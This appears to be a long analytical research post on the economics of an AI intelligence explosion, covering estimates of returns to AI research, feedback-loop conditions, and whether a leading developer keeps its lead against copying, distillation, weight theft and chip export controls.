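In the Jones model, software efficiency grows at the rate δE^λ A^(−β). If this rate has been steady, the growth in research effort, E, must have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives

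λ/β = g_A / g_E

where g_A and g_E are the growth rates of efficiency and effort. If software has become three times as efficient every year while effort has doubled, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Much of this work goes back to *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimate λ/β for computer chess at 0.83. Tadepalli uses their standard error to calculate a range of 0.53 to 1.12. If 0.83 is right, AI that took over chess programming would speed up progress at first, but each doubling would then take longer than the last. The estimate may not apply to language models, which are much more general than chess programs.

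Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the best algorithms of 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power that those of 2012 needed for the same results, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The estimate of λ/β depends as much on who counts as a researcher as on the efficiency data. λ/β would be 2 if the number of researchers doubled every 30 months, and 0.67 if it doubled every 10 months, as OpenAI's own staff has in recent years.

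Eth and Davidson conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, and their estimates of λ/β run from 1 to 4. There are at least three reasons why a figure of this kind could be wrong:

- Efficiency data leave out new abilities. ChatGPT's developers turned GPT-3.5 into a much more useful conversational system, and it is hard to express that as a saving in computing power. This makes λ/β look too low.
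- Researchers have had more chips every year, and a headcount gives people the credit for what the extra experiments contributed. Suppose efficiency triples every year, staff grows 2.3-fold and chips 3.3-fold. Counting only staff, λ/β is 1.3. If chips account for half of the effect of research effort, it is 1.1.
- Growth may not have been steady. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so that λ/β is really 1.25, and research effort goes from growing 35% a year to growing 2.4-fold. The formula then gives 0.44 at first and still only 0.70 two years later, because progress takes years to settle at its new rate. Staff at the leading AI companies has grown about that fast since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

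Tadepalli presents these estimates alongside two others, one from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and one from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Source | Evidence | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | No single figure | 1–4 |
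| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. If λ is 0.5, each doubling would take 107% as long as the last with the central estimate for chess, 98% with Tadepalli's and 85% with Ho and Whitfill's for language models.

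Tadepalli focuses on the computing power needed to run a model because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. The estimate relies mainly on a finding that the computing power needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Pooling this with three estimates for training gives a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the estimated λ/β is barely above 1.

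In Tadepalli's model, AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The evidence on how quickly this happens is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes more than half of the growth in time horizons to extra computing power and still estimates the returns from automation at 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

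Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations draw on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency has lower returns than automation in 80% of the simulations, so efficiency is more likely to be what stops the loop from accelerating.

### How strong the loop is today

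When λ/β is above 1, growth would accelerate if AI did all the research. The loop is weaker while people still do part of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength at this intermediate stage.

Their method uses elasticities (the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another), which multiply along a chain of causes. If 1% better algorithms make models 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability adds 0.3% to research effort, then 1% better algorithms add 0.6% to research effort.

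The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three factors is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is λ/β in the Jones model
- the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability
- the elasticity of AI capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have all roughly tripled every year.

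They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raises the score by roughly 6.5 points. They define capability as the exponential of the score, which makes 6.5 the elasticity, and assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. One ECI point is then worth roughly 15% more effective compute. (The exact figure is 17%, but the calculation treats small logarithmic changes as percentages.)

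The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56. At the threshold, a 16-point increase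 would have made research almost 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is the engineers' own estimate, and other technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. It also applies only to human work, which is just one of the inputs to research. Faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. An older estimate puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of developing a model. If cost shares reflect how much each input matters, a fourfold gain in human productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. That is 3% per point, which lowers the product to 0.19.

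But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points made Anthropic's research 1.3 times as productive and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight raised productivity by about 15%, which is close to the threshold. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

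The result is also sensitive to the return to research. Published estimates of yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for all software progress. If efficiency improves 10-fold while research effort triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, which is below the surveyed 9%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. If efficiency instead improves 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%.

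Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the gain per point, without surveys. They take the percentage by which one ECI point raises the value of each unit of computing power used to run AI researchers, and multiply it by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Older data suggest that the percentage is 15 to 30%. To reach the threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of all research spending if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%. No company publishes this share.

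Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve more quickly at tasks whose answers it can check, such as making code run faster, while its judgement in messier areas improves at the old pace. A leader would then extend its lead in algorithmic efficiency but perhaps not in persuasion or military planning.

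### Feedback through several sectors

The elasticity condition becomes more complicated when several things improve one another. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek work out the general case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Their condition depends on a table that shows how strongly an increase in each thing speeds up the growth of every other. With just software and chips, and made-up numbers, the table could look like this:

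| A 1% increase in | Speeds up software progress by | Speeds up additions to the stock of chips by |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Chips | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Neither software nor chips could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. But if software efficiency rises by 1% and the stock of chips by 0.78%, software progress speeds up by 1.11% and additions to the stock of chips by 0.87%. Both figures are 1.11 times the original increases, so each round of growth speeds up the next. Growth accelerates by itself when this common factor, the dominant eigenvalue of the table, is above 1. If the two cross-effects were 0.2% instead of 0.4%, the eigenvalue would be 0.92 and growth would slow down.

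This is why automating just 5% of research in other sectors can help produce a singularity in Davidson et al.'s simulation.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to AI revenue, which pays for more chips and data. If the software loop supplies 0.56, revenue has to supply the other 0.44. Counting only the money that goes into training compute, each ECI point would have to raise a company's budget by about 7%. That seems achievable given that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but much of that growth might have happened without better models, as more people started using AI, and investors fund most of the companies' spending. This loop is also slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build.

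### Naam's estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This implies that the product of the three factors is now about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 for the surveyed fourfold gain.

The estimate of 0.56 is easier to reconcile with Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 than it looks, because it is based on the most favourable survey. METR's survey figures of 1.4 to 2 times over the same 16 points give a product of 0.14 to 0.28. If salaries are a third of research costs, the product is 0.19 even with the fourfold gain. If running AI researchers takes up a tenth of research spending, the method based on spending shares gives 0.1 to 0.2. The more cautious inputs are therefore consistent with a loop 5 to 10 times too weak, though none of them is well measured.

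Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time took people about 15 minutes. Benchmark results suggest a limit of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long. Naam also points out that in Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

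This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how much research AI can do alone. It is weaker evidence about returns, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still make a researcher much faster. The gap with benchmarks also doesn't affect Tadepalli's estimate, which depends on how fast the time horizon grows, not on its level. OpenAI's July results are a more serious problem for the estimate, because they were about the same as the average for the whole seven months. If the time horizon for real research is hardly growing, automation could be the bottleneck after all. But researchers may have given better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the growth.

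Naam's other arguments concern diminishing returns. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that running many agents in parallel helps to solve more problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. In the Jones model, this would mean a low λ for AI researchers, possibly much lower than for people. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, is evidence against this, since many people attribute the solution to a large group of agents.

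The economist Noah Smith summarizes the wider dispute in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion). Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since any model with a positive β already includes this effect, and growth still accelerates if λ exceeds β.

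Dwarkesh Patel argues, by contrast, that AI research resembles mathematics, because AI can practise on problems with checkable answers. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. If he is right, the gain from each ECI point could rise far above 9% before anyone measures the increase. His comparison is more convincing for making code faster than for designing a new kind of model, which researchers can often test only with large, expensive experiments.

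Smith also lists Naam's argument that AI progress has not accelerated. That argument has been weaker since November, when METR found an acceleration at Anthropic.

### What measurements over a limited range can settle

Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out singular growth, unless one already knows the form of the equation. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA / f(A), so the total time to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

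∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If capability A grows at rate f(A), growth is singular when the integral of 1/f(A) up to infinity is finite. Suppose f(A) equals A up to a million and A² / 1,000,000 after that. Anyone measuring below a million sees ordinary exponential growth, yet capability becomes infinite one unit of time after it passes a million. Conversely, if f(A) equals A² up to a million and 1,000,000 × A after that, growth below a million looks as if it is heading for infinity, but it becomes exponential above that level.

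Ord still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but recommends also looking at how the elasticity is changing and how far the cycle time can fall. He adds that measurements of AI capability are too noisy to settle the question when the true value is near the threshold. Most estimates of λ/β are near that threshold.

Whether a leader gets a decisive advantage depends on much less. For the leader to be ρ times as capable as a follower at level A, the time it takes to get from A to ρA must fit into the lead:

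L ≥ ∫ dA′ / f(A′), from A to ρA

If f(A) = kA, the condition reduces to the doubling-time criterion, L ≥ D × log₂ ρ. Returns above ρA don't affect the result. For a ratio ρ of 10, we need to know the returns over about 3.3 doublings of A, and for a ratio of 1,000, over about ten.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, its next doubling will take three months, and λ is 0.5. In six months, the follower will reach the leader's current level, so the ratio between them will equal the leader's growth over those six months. The power law gives the following results.

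| λ/β | Ratio in 6 months | Ratio in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.83 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.07 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 1.89 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 4 | 5.1 | About 140 |

Over six months, the ratio varies little across the full range of published estimates of λ/β, and the current doubling time matters far more. For the ratio to reach 10 in that time, each doubling would have to take about 58% as long as the last. Even with no duplicated effort, that requires a λ/β of about 4.5, higher than any published estimate. The leader could still reach 10 if its pace jumped for another reason, such as the full automation of its research.

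Over a year, the returns matter a great deal, because the leader has time for about three to nine doublings. But the exact position of the threshold still isn't important. Raising λ/β from 0.99 to 1.07 gives the power law a singularity, but only increases the ratio after a year from 4.0 to 4.3. The difference between 1.07 and 1.89 matters much more to a follower, although both values are above 1.

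### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful quantity to measure is the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates by itself, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Growth accelerates by itself in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Current estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, partly because companies have published little since 2024 about the computing power behind their models. Measuring efficiency gains separately for small and large models would also help, since some algorithms improve efficiency only at large scale.

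Companies could also publish how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how each part has grown. These figures determine the growth rate of total research effort, which is the denominator in every estimate of λ/β, and they show how much a gain in one input raises total effort. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but has published only the totals. The individual ratings would allow a direct estimate of how quickly AI is taking over the work, instead of one based on time horizons.

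A company could test how well labour can replace computing power by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of extra staff. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

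A randomized trial could also replace the survey behind the 9% figure. A company could randomly assign research teams an older or a newer model, then compare their progress on real problems rather than the amount of code they write. A difference of one ECI point would probably be too small to detect, but ten points should be enough. If each point adds 9%, teams with the newer model would be about 2.4 times as productive as the others, compared with about 4.7 times at the threshold.

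## Whether the lead in time holds

The doubling-time criterion assumes that the follower stays a fixed time behind the leader. Kokotajlo originally argued that a leader could keep its lead through several years of rapid progress by hoarding its ideas. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he reports that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that aren't public and the follower has 10. If the follower discovers 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If research then speeds up tenfold and the follower discovers 300 ideas a year, it needs only 0.3 years. The leader is still 90 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has fallen by 90%. To stay three years ahead, it would now need to be 900 ideas ahead.

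Kokotajlo compares two developers that share nothing to identical cars accelerating one after the other on a motorway ramp. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead on the motorway. He then supposes that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, which acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars and supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concludes that when many developers contribute to progress, a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage.

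### Shared and private speed-ups

The lead in time shrinks when everyone speeds up, but so does the lead that a developer needs. Kokotajlo's own historical argument implies this, since it divides the 30 years by the speed-up. The capability ratio is 2^(L/D), where L is the lead and D is the doubling time. If research becomes ten times as fast for everyone, L and D both fall to a tenth. A leader that was 12 months ahead with a 12-month doubling time is now 1.2 months ahead with a 1.2-month doubling time, so it is still twice as capable as the follower.

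One of Kokotajlo's readers asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and said his model was a bit janky. If each idea makes AI 1% more capable, the advantage does depend on the lead in ideas. Capability then doubles every 70 ideas, so a leader who is 90 ideas ahead has AI 2.4 times as capable as the follower's, whether the follower needs three years or 0.3 years to find those ideas.

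If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows. Suppose it again starts 12 months ahead with a 12-month doubling time, then becomes ten times as fast. Six months later, the leader has completed five more doublings and the follower half a doubling, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 45. At its old pace, the follower would need five and a half years to reach the leader's position. If the follower now gets the same speed-up, the lead in time drops to 6.6 months, but the ratio stays at 45.

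Whether the leader in a self-improvement loop keeps its lead depends largely on who gets to use the faster research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast doesn't show that Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals, because they may have sped up as well.

### What an idea is worth

Whether Kokotajlo's wind reduces the capability ratio depends on how ideas combine. Suppose first that they add up, so that capability is proportional to the number of ideas a developer has. The leader has 200 and the follower 110, a ratio of 1.8. The leader then gains another 10,000 ideas, of which 9,000 are public and 1,000 are its own, while the follower gains only the public ones. The leader now has 10,200 ideas and the follower 9,110. The lead has grown from 90 ideas to 1,090, but the ratio has fallen to 1.12, and it will approach 100/90, or about 1.11, if the public share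 of new ideas stays the same.

Now suppose that each idea multiplies capability by 1.01. For every 100 ideas the leader gains, the follower misses ten, which raises the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's by about 10%. Starting from a lead of 90 ideas, the ratio passes 10 after the leader has gained about 1,400 more ideas, and 1,000 after it has gained about 6,000. Public research makes both developers much more capable, but the leader still pulls away.

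Improvements in AI efficiency seem closer to the second case. A trick that cuts the cost of training by 1% usually still cuts it by about 1% after other tricks have made training cheaper. Some tricks overlap, though, because they remove the same waste.

Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. If the gains from ideas add up, the company's ratio settles at only 1.4. If each idea multiplies capability by 1.01, the ratio passes 10 after about 470 more ideas. His guess is plausible only if the gains multiply and the company can keep its ideas to itself.

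### A follower that copies

Followers don't leave private ideas alone. Suppose the leader's capability, A, grows at rate g. The follower's capability, B, would grow more slowly by an amount Δ if it relied on its own research, but it also closes the gap at a catch-up rate d by copying:

dA/dt = gA

dB/dt = (g − Δ)B + d(A − B)

If q is the capability ratio A/B, these equations give

dq/dt = q(Δ − d(q − 1))

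The ratio rises as long as Δ is greater than d(q − 1), and settles at

capability ratio = 1 + Δ/d

If d is 1 per year, a follower closes about 63% of a fixed gap in a year. To stay ten times as capable as the follower, the leader then needs a Δ of 9 per year. If the follower made no progress of its own, the leader would have to double its capability every 28 days.

To reach a ratio of ρ over a follower that does no research of its own, the leader needs a doubling time equal to the half-life of the gap (the time copying alone takes to halve it) divided by ρ − 1. If the half-life is five years, the leader can reach a ratio of 10 by doubling every 6.7 months. If the half-life is two months, the leader has to double about once a week.

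Here, the leader stays ahead only if it keeps growing faster than the follower could through its own research alone. If the two developers are equally good at research, Δ is zero, and any copying eventually brings the ratio down to 1, however large the head start.

Superlinear returns can provide this faster growth. For a leader only slightly ahead, the ratio widens if

(p − 1)g > d

where p is the returns exponent and g is the growth rate without copying. With p at 1.5 and d at 1 per year, capability has to double at least every 4.2 months. With p at 1.1, it has to double every 25 days. Tadepalli's central estimate for λ/β, 1.07, gives a p of about 1.03 if λ is 0.5, and then the doubling time has to be about eight days. Near the threshold, even moderate copying is enough to cancel the effect of superlinear returns on the lead.

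In Sytsma's model, the follower closes a share of the logarithmic gap, and the ratio settles at e^(Δ/d). With d at 1, a tenfold advantage then needs a Δ of only 2.3 instead of 9. His equation fits a case where each idea multiplies capability and the follower picks up a fixed share of the leader's private ideas each year. The first equation fits a follower that copies the finished product and so gains more from copying when the leader is far ahead. Sytsma notes that if catch-up gets stronger as the gap grows, divergence can end in a very large but finite gap.

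Both equations need a value for d, which nobody has measured for AI. Sytsma's rates of technological catch-up go up to 0.3 per year, a range he bases on how quickly ordinary research loses its value. For the upper end of his self-improvement range, he assumes that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up stays private. These choices are reasonable for a model of whole economies over 20 years, but a rival that can query the leader's best AI model every day may catch up much faster.

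It also matters whether copying speeds up along with research. If Δ is 0.5 and d is 1, the ratio settles at 1.5. Multiplying both by ten leaves the ratio at 1.5, but multiplying only Δ by ten raises it to 6. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggests that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research because they depend on people. Kokotajlo agrees that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the industrial revolution, when spies had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. He is unsure whether this effect outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads. The reader's point probably applies to bribing an engineer, but not to copying through a model's public interface, which AI agents can do at machine speed.

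### How capability gets out

Leaks, publications and staff moves mostly spread ideas. A researcher who changes jobs can tell the new employer which experiments failed, which may save it months, but the employer still has to train its own model. Staff moves can also favour the leader because, as Kokotajlo points out, a project with a reputation for being ahead attracts talent and investment more easily.

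A follower that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, immediately gains everything that model can do. Theft doesn't provide the chips to run many copies, or the code and know-how to train the next model. The smooth formula describes theft badly because the follower gains so much in one step. Suppose that, without copying, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would grow 100-fold in a year, and that the follower draws level once a year by stealing the latest model. The ratio is 10 six months after each theft and 100 just before the next one. It is above 10 for half of every year, although the smooth formula with d at 1 gives a constant ratio of only 5.6.

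An open-weight release also helps developers who could never have stolen the model. If the second-best developer releases its weights, every other rival can start from that model. The leader may still be as far ahead of the second-best developer as before, but it now faces many rivals at that level.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. It also accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

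Later campaigns were much larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, with a peak of almost three million a day. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi.

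The number of exchanges doesn't show how much capability they transferred. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House alleged Moonshot used Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, to create Kimi K3. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to original changes in the model's architecture. But a source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot down, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If that is true, distillation had been helping Moonshot at least somewhat.

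### Starting from the leader's latest model

A rival can also use the leader's model as a researcher. Parker Whitfill describes a hypothetical in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill offers this as an objection to the idea, which he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that recursive self-improvement could lock in the American lead over China.

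Whitfill argues that if the leader sells access to an AI researcher, its rivals can speed up too, by an amount that depends on their budgets rather than the quality of their own models. They still need enough chips to train GPT-9, though, and OpenAI can use GPT-8 to start work on GPT-9 before anyone else can.

The replies to Whitfill suggest several ways for the leader to protect itself. It could keep its best general models for internal use and sell weaker or narrow models, or finished products. If AI research needs many copies running for a long time, it could limit how much each customer can run. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it. One reply adds that someone may steal the weights anyway.

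Delaying releases becomes more effective as the loop speeds up. Suppose the leader always uses a model internally for six months before selling it. If capability doubles every six months, outsiders work with a model half as capable as the leader's best. If it doubles every two months, their model is only an eighth as capable. The leader gives up six months of sales of each model in either case, but gains a much larger advantage in the second.

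Anthropic has tried to restrict what customers can do with a model it does sell. The June 2026 system card (a document of safety disclosures) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes measures that make Claude less effective at frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. At first, Fable 5 silently switched some of these requests to a less capable model. Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible after researchers complained, according to Fortune (2026).

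Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objects in a thread also quoted by Willison that Anthropic still uses its best model for its own frontier research, which he argues advances the frontier and increases the imbalance of power. He is right about the imbalance, because helping only the leader's researchers raises Δ. Howard says that if Anthropic wants to slow self-improvement, the company with the best model should be the only one not to use it for frontier research. That would make Δ negative and shrink the gap. The frontier would still advance, contrary to his claim, because a follower could use the best model to build a better one, and another follower could then do the same.

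Such restrictions have had mixed results. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's accusations, Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and research model architectures, which seems to be roughly what Whitfill describes. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, but gave up because Fable's defences were too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The defences forced Zhipu to copy a weaker model, though they didn't stop the copying.

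Governments can also withhold models. On 12 June 2026, the White House told Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The pause kept the models from foreign rivals but also disrupted American cybersecurity and technology companies that relied on them.

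### Sharing that speeds everyone up

Copying helps the follower, but sharing can also speed up the whole field. Burtsev extends his reproduction number, R, to several developers whose improvements help one another. Each developer has its own R, and other numbers measure how much each developer's improvements help the others. Together, these numbers form a table like the one for software and chips above, and if its dominant eigenvalue is above 1, gains grow across the whole network.

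Suppose two developers each have an R of 0.7, and a 1% gain by one also gives the other 0.4% in the next round. If both gain 1%, each gains 1.1% in the next round (0.7% from its own gain and 0.4% from the other's), so both accelerate, although neither could alone.

Now suppose one developer is 1% above the common path and the other 1% below it. The first gets 0.7% from its own loop but loses 0.4% because the other is behind, which leaves it only 0.3% above the path. The other ends up 0.3% below. The lead shrinks in every round while the two developers' shared progress speeds up. This example has an intelligence explosion, but neither developer gains a decisive advantage from it.

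Burtsev simulates three networks. He places human-level AI halfway to the limit of the current research paradigm and superintelligence 80% of the way. The times in the table are for whichever developer gets there first.

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Time to human-level AI | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
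| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 years | 4.5 years |

Among the closed laboratories, the leader starts with an R of exactly 1, the others start below 1, and they share little, so the gap between them gradually widens. In the open ecosystem, every developer starts below 1, but strong sharing makes the network as a whole self-amplifying. It has the least research effort of the three scenarios but reaches superintelligence first, after 12.6 years. In the global competition, rival blocs put in more effort than the open ecosystem but share less. Their combined R is about 1.15, and they reach human-level AI first but superintelligence almost a year after the open ecosystem.

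All of Burtsev's inputs are illustrative, and the networks differ in several ways, so these times aren't forecasts or a clean test of openness. Still, the open network beats the closed one despite less effort and a longer delay, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from sharing. A leader that stops sharing may therefore become harder to copy but also lose the help it was getting from everyone else. If its own R is below 1, closing itself off could end the acceleration it hoped to benefit from.

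### Capital, chips and export controls

A leader can also lengthen its lead by holding others back. Kokotajlo points out that large companies with a technological lead often lobby for regulations that make it harder to enter the market.

A leader with more capital can buy more chips, but copying limits the software lead those chips produce. In the earlier example with linear returns and a λ of 0.5, a leader with twice the follower's chips reached ten times the follower's software efficiency after about eight years. If the follower copies at a rate of 1 per year, the leader's software efficiency never exceeds about 1.3 times the follower's. The leader still has twice the chips, so its effective compute is at most about 2.6 times the follower's.

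Export controls make it harder for the follower to get its own chips. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but it was less clear whether Chinese companies could rent the same computing power in other countries, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals too.

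Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a company headquartered in China more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule can also cover chips already in a data centre if the operator starts using them this way (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Some operators that were already renting to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

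Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The person also said that chips available in China couldn't make up for the loss, and estimated that Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027.

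If Moonshot released yearly and each release improved capability by only as much as a half-yearly one does now, its doubling time would be twice as long. Larger improvements per release could offset the longer wait.

Distillation defences and chip controls affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences will probably have an effect sooner, because distilled data is useful for refining a model after pretraining. Limits on computing power matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Reuters' sources say that safeguards against distillation helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, and that the chip rule could push its release into 2027.

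The two measures also reinforce each other, because chip controls raise Δ and distillation defences lower d. Suppose both developers double their capability every three months until the follower loses its overseas chips and its own research slows to a doubling every six months. Δ is then about 1.4 per year. If the follower keeps copying at a rate of 1 per year, the ratio settles at only 2.4. If the leader's defences cut the copying rate to 0.14 per year (a five-year half-life), the ratio settles at about 11. Even then, the ratio takes roughly two and a half years to rise from 2 to 10, which gives the follower time to find other chips and other models to copy.

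According to The Business Times, Moonshot has tried to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. One company's defences therefore do little to lower d if a rival's model is nearly as good and easier to copy.

How long the chip controls raise Δ depends partly on Huawei. Zhipu and DeepSeek are learning to use its Ascend processors for training. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance leading Western developers get. If they can, and the follower in the example returns to doubling every three months, Δ will fall back to zero and even slow copying will start to close the gap.

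## How far growth can run before the follower catches up

In the formulas for copying, the leader's capability grows without limit, but in reality something will probably stop it. Ord points out that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens at a maximum, and that the same could easily be true of an intelligence explosion.

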